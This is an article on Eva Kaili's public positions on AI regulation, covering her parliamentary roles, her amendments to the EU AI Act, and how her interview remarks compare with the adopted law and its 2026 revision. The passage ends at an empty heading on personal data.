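# Eva Kaili's public positions on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

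## Kaili's role in the European Parliament and the law under debate

Eva Kaili is a Greek politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024. Until December 2022 she belonged to its centre-left group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). From 2017 to 2022 she chaired the Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), which advises members on new technologies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for uses that could do serious harm, and adds few or none for the rest.

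Kaili talked about regulating AI in interviews, at conferences and in short statements from about 2018 until late 2022. She was not one of the Act's negotiators, so those remarks had no direct effect on its text. But she signed 50 amendments to it, which show what she wanted in the law more exactly than any interview.

### Her posts and their powers

STOA is a panel of members that commissions studies and holds events for the rest of the Parliament. In *AI-related activities*, STOA describes its job as scientific foresight, which means trying to make policymakers aware of new research and what it might mean for policy. It does not draft laws or vote on them. Any influence it has comes through what other members read and hear, which is hard to trace. The European Science-Media Hub credits the panel with "feeding the discussions" leading up to the AI Act in *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence*.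 STOA runs the Hub, so this fairly modest estimate is the panel's own.

In January 2020 STOA announced a Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), with Kaili as chair. The Centre had no legislative powers either. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), which carries the Centre's name, gives an idea of its work. It catalogues studies, blog posts, videos, events and e-books from STOA and other parts of the Parliament's research service. One entry is a study of AI in road transport, and another is a two-page briefing on what would happen if AI managed traffic as well as driving.

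Kaili also sat on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Eva Kaili*, a speaker biography from her time as Vice-President. The Parliament decided in June 2020 to create AIDA to analyse AI's future impact on the EU economy, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament's AI committee held constitutive meeting*. Its members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as chair. Kaili was not among the four vice-chairs named in the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. AIDA could make recommendations but could not legislate. Kaili and five colleagues proposed an amendment to its report to add a reference to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to a European Parliament document.

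On 18 January 2022 the Parliament elected her one of its 14 Vice-Presidents in the first round, with 454 votes, as Protothema reported in *Eva Kaili elected Vice-President of the European Parliament* (2022). Her portfolio included the Parliament's own information technology strategy and the STOA panel. Vice-Presidents chair sittings and help run the institution, but they have no extra say over a bill.

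Kaili's most direct route to the text was through the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), but even there she was not among the main negotiators. The committees on the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) jointly led on the Act. The European Parliament's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022) names Brando Benifei and Tudorache as their rapporteurs, the members who draft the Parliament's position and negotiate it. ITRE contributed an opinion, and the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) names Eva Maydell as its drafter. *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, from the independent parliamentary database Parltrack, lists Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish member of Kaili's own group, as a "shadow", a member who follows the file for another political group and negotiates compromises.

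Kaili could table amendments to the AI Act, as other members could, but an amendment changes the text only if a committee votes for it. The Delphi biography calls her a "draftsperson" of legislation on AI, among other subjects, but that description does not fit her role in the AI Act.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission wrote the Act as a law for the single market. The first recital, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, sets the aim of one uniform set of rules, so that AI products can move freely and member states do not add their own restrictions unless the Act allows them. The rules are risk-based, meaning that legal duties grow with the harm a use of AI could cause.

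The Commission proposed to ban four uses of AI, which it placed in the highest risk category. The first two were AI that manipulates people in ways they are not consciously aware of and AI that exploits the weaknesses of children or people with disabilities, where either is likely to cause harm. The third was "social scoring" by public authorities, in which a state rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and treats them worse on that basis. The fourth was police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition on a street camera.

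This last ban had large exceptions. Parltrack's *50 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces much of the Commission's wording, and the mechanism went roughly like this:

1. A member state first had to pass a national law permitting the practice. Without one, the ban held in full.
2. Police could then use live identification for three purposes: to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in serious crimes. The crimes had to be on an EU list of 32 offences and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.
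3. Police had to weigh the harm they hoped to prevent against the effect on everyone whom the cameras would scan, and to limit the time, place and people involved.
4. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police could start first and ask afterwards.

The ban did not reach private companies or purposes other than law enforcement. Those remained under data-protection law.

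Most of the Act deals with high-risk systems, the category below banned uses. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device or a machine, or if it served a purpose listed in Annex III of the proposal, which included hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system had to manage its risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and train it on data that were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. People had to be able to oversee the system effectively while it was in use, and it had to withstand attacks such as "data poisoning", where someone tampers with the training data. Before selling the system, the provider had to put it through a conformity assessment to check that it met all these requirements. An outside body assessed some systems, but in many cases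 the provider could do the assessment alone.

The Commission also proposed transparency duties that applied whether or not a system was high-risk. People had to be told when they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious, and when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Anyone who used AI to make a realistic fake image, recording or video of a person or event had to label it as artificial. For all other systems, such as spam filters, the Commission proposed no new obligations but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

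Under the proposal, each member state would name national authorities to supervise the market and enforce the law. The heads of these authorities would sit with the EU's data-protection supervisor on a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which would issue opinions and guidance but have no enforcement powers. The proposal also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm could test a new system under a regulator's guidance before putting it on sale.

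### From the White Paper to the revision of 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes a White Paper on AI, setting out options for regulation |
| September 2020 | AIDA holds its first meeting |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| April 2022 | Benifei and Tudorache present their draft report |
| May 2022 | The Parliament adopts AIDA's recommendations |
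| June 2022 | ITRE adopts its opinion |
| June 2023 | The Parliament settles its negotiating position |
| December 2023 | The Parliament and the member states' governments reach a deal |
| March 2024 | The Parliament adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The text changed a good deal before it became law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024) credits the Parliament with a longer list of bans, a fundamental-rights impact assessment for high-risk systems and a right for citizens to complain. The final Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and gives an AI Office inside the Commission powers to enforce those rules. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, days before Kaili's part in the debate ended.

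The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed several of the dates. The Commission had published the package that led to these changes on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The revising law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "AI Omnibus", took effect on 27 July 2026. It kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows, and most of the transparency duties have applied since then. The larger change was a delay to the high-risk rules. The rules for the stand-alone uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI inside regulated products and 2 August 2027 as the deadline for member states to set up their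 sandboxes.

Besides postponing parts of the law, the revision added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. As of early December 2026, the prohibitions are in force, but the requirements for high-risk systems, which made up most of the Commission's 2021 proposal, do not yet apply.

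### The amendments she signed

Parltrack lists 50 amendments to the AI Act under Kaili's name: 45 in ITRE, dated 31 March 2022, and five in the two lead committees, dated 13 June 2022. The European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022) confirms the first two and shows that Ivo Hristov, a Bulgarian member of her S&D group, also signed them. Parltrack's *45 Amendments of Ivo HRISTOV related to 2021/0106(COD)* begins with the same two and has the same total as her ITRE list, so the whole ITRE batch was probably joint. It is impossible to tell which of them, or whose staff, drafted a given line. Kumpula-Natri signed other amendments in *Amendments 127* on behalf of the S&D group, but Kaili and Hristov did not sign theirs that way.

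Eighteen of the 45 amendments deal with remote biometric identification, and together they would have rewritten the Commission's ban on police use. Kaili and Hristov deleted all three exceptions, the rules on court approval and the option for national laws, and substituted a ban on biometric identification systems "that allow the comprehensive or large-scale surveillance of natural persons in any context", including workplaces. This was broader than the Commission's version in most respects, since it covered private operators and private spaces and was not limited to live footage. It may have been narrower in one respect, because a tool that could identify a single person but not monitor a crowd would arguably have fallen outside it.

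They proposed three further bans. The first was on AI that processes brain data to read or influence someone's thoughts against their will or in a harmful way. The second was on using biometric data to sort people into groups such as ethnicity, gender or political orientation. The third was on predictive policing, meaning systems that estimate whether a person or group will offend, or that forecast crimes from profiles and past behaviour. The proposal would also have let the Commission update the list of banned practices by itself, without a full new law.

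They wanted the Board to work towards an independent European Regulatory Agency for Artificial Intelligence within two years of the Act's entry into force. The agency would have audited impact assessments, investigated suspected human rights violations by algorithms, and approved or rejected proposed uses in sensitive fields such as private health care. That last power comes close to a licensing system, which the Commission had not proposed.

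Kaili and Hristov proposed adding the sentence "All AI systems shall be explainable by design" to the article on human oversight. The article is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so they may have meant only those. Read literally, the sentence covers every AI system on the market, including the many whose developers cannot explain individual outputs, so it could have had the widest reach of all their proposed changes. The same amendment would have required AI to complement human decisions and never replace them.

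The pair also made more specific proposals. They wanted users to be able to shut off an app's microphone and camera when they are not using the app, and people who choose to live offline to still have access to essential services. They called for special attention to AI in children's toys and wanted systems that predict health outcomes to count as high-risk. They also asked the EU to consider, in a separate law, an Artificial Intelligence Adjustment Fund to help labour markets adapt. Five members, including Radosław Sikorski and Jerzy Buzek, tabled a similar proposal in the same committee.

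Very few items in the list would have made the law easier on companies. Representatives of small firms and start-ups could have been invited to Board meetings, and training data would have had to be only "sufficiently" relevant and representative. The new bans, the agency and the longer high-risk list would have increased regulation.

The amendments are limited evidence because tabling one takes little effort and 50 is not many for this file. Parltrack lists 113 for Kumpula-Natri, and the numbering in the lead committees runs past 3,200. Kaili also took only a small part of the programme to those lead committees, where members would settle the Parliament's text. Her five amendments there concern the adjustment fund, brain data (twice), health predictions and a new proposal to treat online advertising systems as high-risk. None of them covers the surveillance ban or the agency. She may have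 left those subjects to colleagues on the lead committees, but this is a guess.

### The end of her mandate

Belgian police arrested Kaili on 9 December 2022 in an investigation, unrelated to AI, into alleged corruption and money laundering connected with Qatar. The authorities charged her with corruption, which she denies. The Parliament removed her as Vice-President four days after the arrest. She kept her seat until July 2024 but did not stand again. In February 2026 a Belgian appeal court rejected defence arguments that the investigation was flawed. The investigation was still open in September, when Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec* described her as a main suspect. A month later, in Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026), she pointed to a Milan court's decision to shelve the case there and called the affair a judicial scandal.

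## What she said about risk levels, bans and enforcement

Kaili gave her fullest account of the AI Act in a conversation with Michael Kratsios, a former chief technology officer of the United States who was then managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They spoke for about 45 minutes at TransformX, Scale AI's conference, and the company posted the transcript, *AI Regulation is Coming*, on 6 October 2021. Kratsios mostly asked what the law covered, who would enforce it, whether firms would have to show anyone their code, and how long they had.

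When Kaili spoke to Kratsios, the Commission's proposal was less than six months old and her own amendments were almost six months away. She expected the text to be "completely different at the end of this process". Much of what she said therefore describes the draft or lists open questions, and only some of it states her own position. The transcript is also rough, with "trial logs" for "trilogues" (the closed talks in which the Parliament and the governments settle a law), so her quoted words may not be exact.

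### Risk levels

Kratsios suggested that low-risk AI fell outside the Act. Kaili replied that the Act would cover low-risk uses too, but "maybe with less requirements", to leave room for innovation. Each was partly right about the draft. As Pingen (2021) explained in the criminal-law journal *eucrim*, chatbots had minimal transparency duties, while systems such as spam filters had none.

Her examples of high-risk fields were health, transport (including autonomous vehicles) and justice, by which she meant law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's draft was less sweeping, because it classified particular uses and products, not whole sectors. Under Article 6, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already required an outside body to assess. Many AI tools for diagnosis would have met that test, but a hospital's appointment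 software would not. Annex III separately listed high-risk uses in policing and border control.

Autonomous vehicles fit the draft least well. Article 2 exempted AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from everything except a clause on reviewing the Act later, so a self-driving car could count as high-risk and still be subject to almost none of the Act's direct requirements.

Kaili did not know whether the final law would work by sector or by grades of application, but she thought regulators would need to understand why someone had designed a system. The draft had a similar concept, "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. She also suggested that a company's size and its reach across the EU might affect how authorities supervised it. The draft contained little of this. It required assessment bodies to consider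 small firms when setting fees, but a start-up selling a hiring tool had much the same core duties as a multinational. Later in the interview, she said the Act would not burden smaller companies as long as they cause no harm, which is closer to the text.

### Checks before and after sale

Kaili expected human oversight and bias monitoring to be mandatory, at least for the riskier systems, because people design AI and their designs are imperfect. She prioritized health, where a biased algorithm could discriminate against patients or exclude them. Oversight in the draft included built-in limits that a system could not override, and supervisors with the training and authority to step in.

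She also argued that "you cannot just have one check", since systems that use deep learning change during their life cycle. The draft also required providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and it required a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. She did not mention an exception for systems that go on learning, whose changes did not count as a substantial modification if the provider had planned them in advance and included them in the first assessment. This exception covered the systems that worried her, though providers would still have had to monitor them.

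On conformity assessment, she said one of the main debates would be how much self-assessment to allow, and whether the checks should happen at national or European level. She did not say how much self-assessment she would accept. Under the Commission's proposal, providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products would as a rule assess themselves, and only remote biometric identification needed an outside body. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for example, could have certified its own product. The Commission reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with these other risks, so it wanted to limit their role "at least in an initial phase". In March 2022, Kaili and Hristov proposed an agency with power to approve or reject sensitive uses, which suggests that she came to find the Commission's approach too lenient in some fields.

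She described enforcement as a choice between the new Artificial Intelligence Board and the data protection authorities. That was not quite the choice in the draft, which gave the Board an advisory role (Article 56) and required member states to designate their own authorities (Article 59), as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission* summarised. She may have been thinking of proposals to strengthen the Board, or she may have overstated its powers. She guessed that inspections would take place nationally, with some monitoring and authority at European level.

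Kratsios then raised source code, which companies treat as a trade secret. Kaili thought the discussion would take a long time but expected authorities to get "some access" in specific cases, probably for high-risk systems. She wanted clear rules with no grey zones, and said the industry mainly wanted this too. She made the issue sound more open than it was, since Article 64 of the Commission's proposal already gave authorities access on a reasoned request when they needed the code to check that a high-risk system met the requirements.

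### Manipulation, deepfakes and mind-reading

Kaili gave her clearest support for a ban when she said companies should not use subliminal techniques, which influence people without their being aware of it. In the same answer she complained that the draft was vague, because even targeted advertising could fall within its ban. But Article 5 banned these techniques only if they distorted someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Most advertising would not meet that condition. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis of the draft's prohibitions, found that the ban on manipulation covered only a "very rare and narrow set of practices". The draft's wording supports that finding over Kaili's concern that the ban was too broad.

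She wanted stricter requirements for AI systems used by people under 18. The draft AI Act banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, but only where harm was likely, and it had no separate duties for systems that minors use.

She was milder about deepfakes, which she said people make for services or "even for fun". She thought the law should perhaps require at least a notice telling people that a video is fake or that they are talking to a bot, and she expected the final Act to include this. The Commission had already proposed both notices.

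Near the end of the interview she turned to emotion recognition, predictive policing, scoring and technology that reads thoughts. Her example of emotion recognition was a system that detects a person's sexuality or political orientation to profit from it. The draft classed such systems as biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their body data, whereas emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions. In most settings the draft only required that people exposed to either be notified. She also described credit scoring in terms that better fit social scoring, referring to the television series *Black Mirror*. The draft banned social scoring by public authorities but allowed credit scoring under conditions, as a high-risk use.

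These remarks are loose, and she proposed no rules to go with them. But some months later, in March 2022, she and Hristov proposed the three extra bans, which addressed her worries about predictive policing, sensitive traits and mind-reading. She therefore held these concerns before she signed the amendments, whoever drafted them.

In her one comment about where AI might lead, she said the definition of AI could range from simple automation to superintelligence, whose decisions people cannot understand. If such systems could also carry out their decisions autonomously, she said, people would have "minimum control". (The transcript has "cannot" where the sense seems to require "can".) She wanted AI to complement human decision-making, not replace it, and later signed an amendment to that effect. A recital in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence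 Act* (2024) leaves out the low end of her range by excluding software that only executes rules written by people, and treats the capacity to infer as a key feature of AI. The Act has no category for superintelligence.

### Mass surveillance in June, an open question in October

Four months before the interview was posted, Kaili had described the same draft in firmer terms. Her statement to the AI International Accord Committee appears in Boston Global Forum's *Eva Kaili participated at the AI International Accord Committee* (2021). In it, she said Europe was setting high standards with the Act, "prohibiting mass surveillance, intrusive monitoring and social scoring practices". The Boston Global Forum, a US think tank, was promoting an international agreement on AI through the committee, and Michael Dukakis Institute's *The AI International Accord Committee welcomes new member Eva Kaili*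 (2021) announced her membership.

This overstated what the draft banned. Article 5 banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and it contained no general ban on mass surveillance or intrusive monitoring. Its closest provision banned police from using live biometric identification, with three exceptions. That ban did not cover private operators or police use of the software on recorded footage, which the draft called "post" identification.

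To find one suspect in a railway station, a live identification system has to scan every face that passes. This would have been true even under the June wording, whose exceptions allowed only targeted searches. One could fairly defend that wording on the ground that the purpose of the searches was limited, so police could not have used live identification to keep track of everyone.

She may have picked up the phrase from earlier descriptions of the plan, though this is only a guess. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Building the Framework for an AI International Accord*, which dates from before the Commission published its proposal, has a headline about a possible EU ban on AI for "mass surveillance and social credit scores". Her statement pairs the same two subjects.

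In October she told Kratsios that facial recognition would be one of the biggest debates, and that the Parliament had yet to decide whether to "completely ban it in the public space or not". She said members of her own group disagreed about it, as did members of what appears to be the centre-right European People's Party (the transcript garbles the name). She asked for a thorough discussion of when anyone should use the technology, if at all, but did not give her own answer. Later, in a passage about personal data rather than facial recognition, she said, "I'm not pro-banning technologies", and argued that people should be able to refuse companies the use of their data or get a reward for it.

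The two statements are consistent if in June she was loosely summarising the partial ban that the Commission had proposed, and in October she was discussing whether the Parliament would make it a complete one. Her remark about technologies also fits if she meant that the law should forbid harmful uses and leave the underlying technology legal. Article 5 does this by banning "practices", so the same face-matching software can be illegal on a police camera and legal for unlocking a phone. She cannot have meant that she opposed every ban, since she had just said that subliminal techniques should not be used.

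This reading seems the most plausible, but it does not make the June statement accurate. It is also somewhat inconsistent with the March 2022 amendment, which would have banned biometric systems that "allow" large-scale surveillance. Banning a system for what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way, comes close to banning a technology. Kaili may have hardened her view over the winter. She may also have chosen her emphasis to suit the audience, which was a forum on democratic principles in June and an AI company's conference in October.

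### Her expectations and the adopted Act

Most of what Kaili expected is in the final law, but this is weak evidence of foresight because the Commission's draft already contained many of the same rules. The cases where legislators changed the draft or she went beyond it are more interesting.

**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can supervise effectively. Supervisors must be able to interpret an output, override it and stop the system, and they should stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much. Before an organisation acts on a match from remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two of the fields that Kaili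 singled out as high-risk can therefore have weaker oversight in this respect. The dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* show that none of these duties applies yet.

The law closely matches her argument on monitoring after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies. The Commission's *Recital 155* links this to systems that keep learning after release. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that providers of high-risk systems must also have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. The 2026 revision allows providers and users of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias, but does not require them to, so the Act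 still does not make bias monitoring mandatory outside the high-risk category.

**Deepfakes and bots.** Both notices are now law. Under *Art. 50 AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, except in authorised crime-fighting, and a lighter duty applies to art and satire. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* adds that chatbots and avatars must be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI.

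The Act goes further than Kaili did by also requiring providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. The EU decided that a notice was not enough for sexual deepfakes, and in 2026 it banned systems intended to make them, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards.

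**Manipulation and sensitive uses.** Recital 29 of the adopted text settles her question about advertising by stating that lawful, common commercial practices, including in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Parliament addressed much of what else worried her in June 2023, when it backed bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, as the World Economic Forum (2023) reported. The final Act's bans are narrower. It forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and predictions that a person will offend based only on profiling or personality traits. It also bans using biometric data to infer someone's sexual orientation or political opinions, the example she had given Kratsios.

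Negotiators dropped the complete ban on facial recognition in public. Amnesty International condemned this in *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*. Police can still use live identification in limited cases. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists prior authorisation, registration and notification among the safeguards.

Kaili correctly predicted that authorities would have limited access to source code, and the limits became tighter than in the draft. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess a high-risk system, and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It must then keep what it learns confidential. Authorities do have full access to training data, though, where they need it for their work.

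**Enforcement bodies.** Neither of the two candidates she named became the sole enforcer. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, and financial supervisors do so for banks. For sensitive public uses such as policing, border control and justice, member states must choose their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The Commission's AI Office coordinates joint investigations across borders. Her guess about national inspections overseen by some European authority was therefore good. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found powers over the banned practices "highly scattered", and about a year after the bans took effect no authority had announced any action under them.

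Kaili's least accurate prediction was about the timetable. She expected the Parliament to agree its position before the summer of 2022 and thought there would be "something more concrete" by the end of that year, after talks with the governments. By then only the governments had a position, which they adopted on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. The Parliament's position and the deal both came about a year later than she had forecast.

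Part of the delay came at the start. Kaili knew that Parliament still had to assign the file to a committee, and she allowed a couple of months for that. A parliamentary briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, at one point provisionally named the internal market committee as the only one responsible. That committee eventually had to share the lead with the civil liberties committee.

Her predictions about what would happen after adoption were more accurate. She thought the strictest obligations could apply almost at once, while companies would have at most two years to adjust. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the first bans applied six months after the Act entered into force. The general application date came two years after entry into force. The original schedule also gave two years for the high-risk uses in Annex III, but it gave three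 for AI in regulated products, which was longer than she had expected. The 2026 revision postponed both deadlines. According to the revising law, the technical standards and the national bodies for supervision and assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

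## Innovation, trust and ethics in design

Kaili argued that rules on AI would help companies as well as restrain them. She made an early version of this argument on 29 January 2020, at a STOA workshop with Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy. The Commission published its White Paper three weeks later. The fullest written account is *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (2020), a summary by the STOA official Kritikos, so the wording of her argument there is mostly his.

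Kaili opened by describing AI as a battlefield between people who wanted transnational control over its uses and people who favoured digital protectionism and local solutions. She then asked how Europe could achieve digital sovereignty without protectionism. Digital sovereignty roughly means that Europe sets its own terms for technology it largely buys from abroad. In closing, she called for smart, enforceable regulation based on principles, with positive obligations (requirements to act, rather than bans) that help developers build in values such as transparency and explainability.

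She told Euronews at the event that without regulation "you have to deal with more problems, and it's more difficult to go back", as Dartford reported in *'Artificial Intelligence may be life or death for you,' says Vestager*. This is plausible, because a product that already has millions of users is hard to redesign or withdraw. But legislators who act early may not yet understand what they are regulating. Kaili had made that point about blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central record-keeper. In *Out With the Old?* (2017), an article for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, she wrote that nobody can regulate a technology that is still evolving: "Let the innovation deliver its fruits first." She also wanted "smart regulation" then, and something firmer than a light touch, so the two positions are not complete opposites. She may have thought AI more dangerous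 or more mature than blockchain, but she did not explain why her positions differed.

At the workshop, Andrea Renda, a researcher at the think tank CEPS, gave two examples relevant to Kaili's wish for explainability. He asked whether he would care how AI cut a data centre's energy use, but said people might well want to know how it decided who gets the only available kidney. The "explainable by design" amendment that Kaili and Hristov later signed does not distinguish between such uses. The adopted Act broadly does, because its main duties to make outputs understandable apply to high-risk systems.

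### One rulebook for 27 states

By October 2021 her case had become more economic. She told Kratsios that the EU had 27 member states with different languages, tax systems and legal systems, while the internet had no such barriers. According to the Scale AI transcript, she said one AI law would give companies legal certainty across all of them. She compared this with the end of high roaming charges and of geo-blocking, in which websites redirected customers or charged them differently by country. She had worked on the geo-blocking law. She accepted that American start-ups could raise money more easily, but thought a company that succeeded across Europe's large market could then become global.

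If every EU country had its own AI law, an Athens start-up selling software for screening job applicants would need legal advice on each law before selling in that country. Under a single law, it would pay for that advice roughly once and could spread the cost over more customers. This argument is weakened by the fact that no member state had a comprehensive AI law in 2021, so the Act mostly prevented fragmentation that had not yet happened. A company selling only in Greece would bear the new costs and save very little.

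Asked about protectionism, Kaili seems to have answered that foreign companies should follow the same rules as European ones. She wanted a "one stop shop" to authorise applications from the United States or China, and said the ambition was to collaborate with America, not to compete. But in the same answer she spoke of staying ahead in a "cold tech war".

The other part of her argument was about trust. She made it in amendments to a Parliament report on AI and robotics, which she signed alone or with others and which are listed in Parltrack's *89 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2018/2088(INI)*. The draft report already contained the argument that innovation would slow if consumers refused the technology, and one amendment changed "consumers" to "society". Another included the claim that ethics by design offers "greater opportunity for innovation" than working without it. In April 2021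 she applied similar reasoning to the Data Governance Act, a separate law on data sharing. Parltrack's *Activities of Eva KAILI related to 2020/0340(COD)* includes an amendment with the claim that cybersecurity standards will "inspire trust" and make sharing safer. These arguments are reasonable, but the amendments cite no evidence that such rules increase adoption or investment.

She also expected the AI Act to make it easier to exchange data. She told Kratsios that early in the pandemic, EU countries had collected health data to different standards and could not merge it, so AI systems could not use the data to find patterns. This is a good example of the harm fragmentation does, but the Act was a poor remedy. It sets quality requirements for the data that providers of high-risk systems use, and does not make hospitals record cases in the same format. In March 2022 she and Hristov proposed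 that the Act "shall facilitate the exchange of data" for academic and scientific work, but did not say how.

Her precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. She said everybody had welcomed it, and that it was needed to prevent cases like Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns. As proof that it worked, she cited a recent fine on WhatsApp, which she put at about 220 million. The fine shows that authorities sometimes enforce the law, but it is little evidence of the law's effect on innovation. She was also critical of the GDPR, calling it outdated later in the same conversation. Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2217(INI)*, on the EU's data strategy, includes a statement that people lack the technical standards and tools to exercise their GDPR rights easily.

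### Certainty under the adopted Act

Legal certainty is worth much less to a company that cannot predict compliance costs or how authorities will enforce the rules. So far, the Act has made both more predictable for low-risk AI than for high-risk AI.

Kaili's promise of light duties holds for most AI systems. In a written answer to the Parliament, Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the vast majority of them escaped the Act's main obligations. She was defending the law, but its text supports her claim. A small company still has to work out which category its product belongs to, and this may be the expensive part of complying if the product is borderline.

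Providers of high-risk systems have had much less certainty. The 2026 revision postponed their duties only six days before the first would have applied. Most companies probably expected the delay, but they could not rely on it until it was law. Those that prepared on time paid for compliance well over a year early, while competitors that waited saved the money. Late technical standards also made planning harder, because standards turn broad duties, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into tests a company can run and budget for. Postponing the duties was probably better than applying them without standards, but companies now have reason to doubt the next deadline.

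Some politicians who favoured a law on AI thought the original was too burdensome. When negotiators agreed on the revision, Tsiodras, a Greek MEP from the centre-right New Democracy party, said AI needed a regulatory framework but not "excessive bureaucracy", according to Ellada24.

Enforcement is also hard to predict, since national authorities do most of it and there are few decisions so far. The EU has the single text that Kaili wanted, but a company selling in both Greece and Ireland also needs the two countries' regulators to interpret it the same way, and it is still unclear whether they will.

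### Ethics inside companies

Kaili's idea of ethics by design was fairly demanding in the amendments on AI and robotics. Under them, developers would build in security and ethics from the outset and accept legal liability for the quality of their technology. Designers would get training to consider fairness and explainability from the start. Nobody would deploy a decision-making algorithm without first assessing its impact, unless the algorithm clearly had no significant effect on people's lives. According to one amendment, a transparent system can still be unfair or unsafe, and accountability is the most important requirement.

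In her closing remarks at a STOA workshop on 23 March 2021, Kaili called for a harmonised European approach to designing new technologies and for more work with the people who would use them (García Higuera, Kritikos et al., *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies*, 2021). One panel at the workshop agreed that certification schemes and self-regulation were not enough to deal with algorithmic bias.

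Kaili's advice to companies in October sounds softer. After Kratsios mentioned an internal board at Microsoft that reviews new uses of AI, she said companies should start doing internal ethical reviews, with their own procedures for "self-assessment and self-regulation". This was advice for the period before the Act applied, and she still wanted governments and international bodies to decide which standards belonged in a code of conduct and which in law. She therefore did not contradict the panel, but she did not say what should happen when a company's reviewers approve something harmful.

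She also had a lot of faith in engineers. She said the IEEE, an international association of engineers, was discussing a code of conduct for them. A manager may set the task, but the engineer makes many design decisions that nobody else understands in detail, and so has "a lot of room to design it in an ethical way". For example, an engineer might leave location tracking off by default in a new app, even though leaving it on would bring in more data to sell.

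This seems right about small decisions but too hopeful about large ones. If the app makes money from tracking, the engineer will probably lose the argument. Unlike doctors, most software engineers have no licence that they could lose for breaking professional rules. The earlier amendment is the stronger proposal because it paired ethics with legal liability, which gives the employer a reason to listen.

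She suggested a board to look for minimum international standards that could apply beyond an alliance of democracies. Its members would come from large organisations such as the IEEE, the OECD (a group of mainly rich democracies) and the International Labour Organization. She had supported the Boston Global Forum's plan for an international accord in June. She also discussed international cooperation and human autonomy with the OECD's Anthony Gooch in a podcast that Boucher describes in *New STOA series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (2021).

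Kaili told Kratsios that agreement was possible "even with China", which she thought was moving towards something like the GDPR, although she admitted nobody knew how it would work in practice. A standard that both the EU and China accepted would probably be low. One of the amendments on AI and robotics had included a request that the Commission protect Europeans from systems for ranking citizens like those China was planning, and agreement would be hardest to reach on those systems.

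### Choices about personal data

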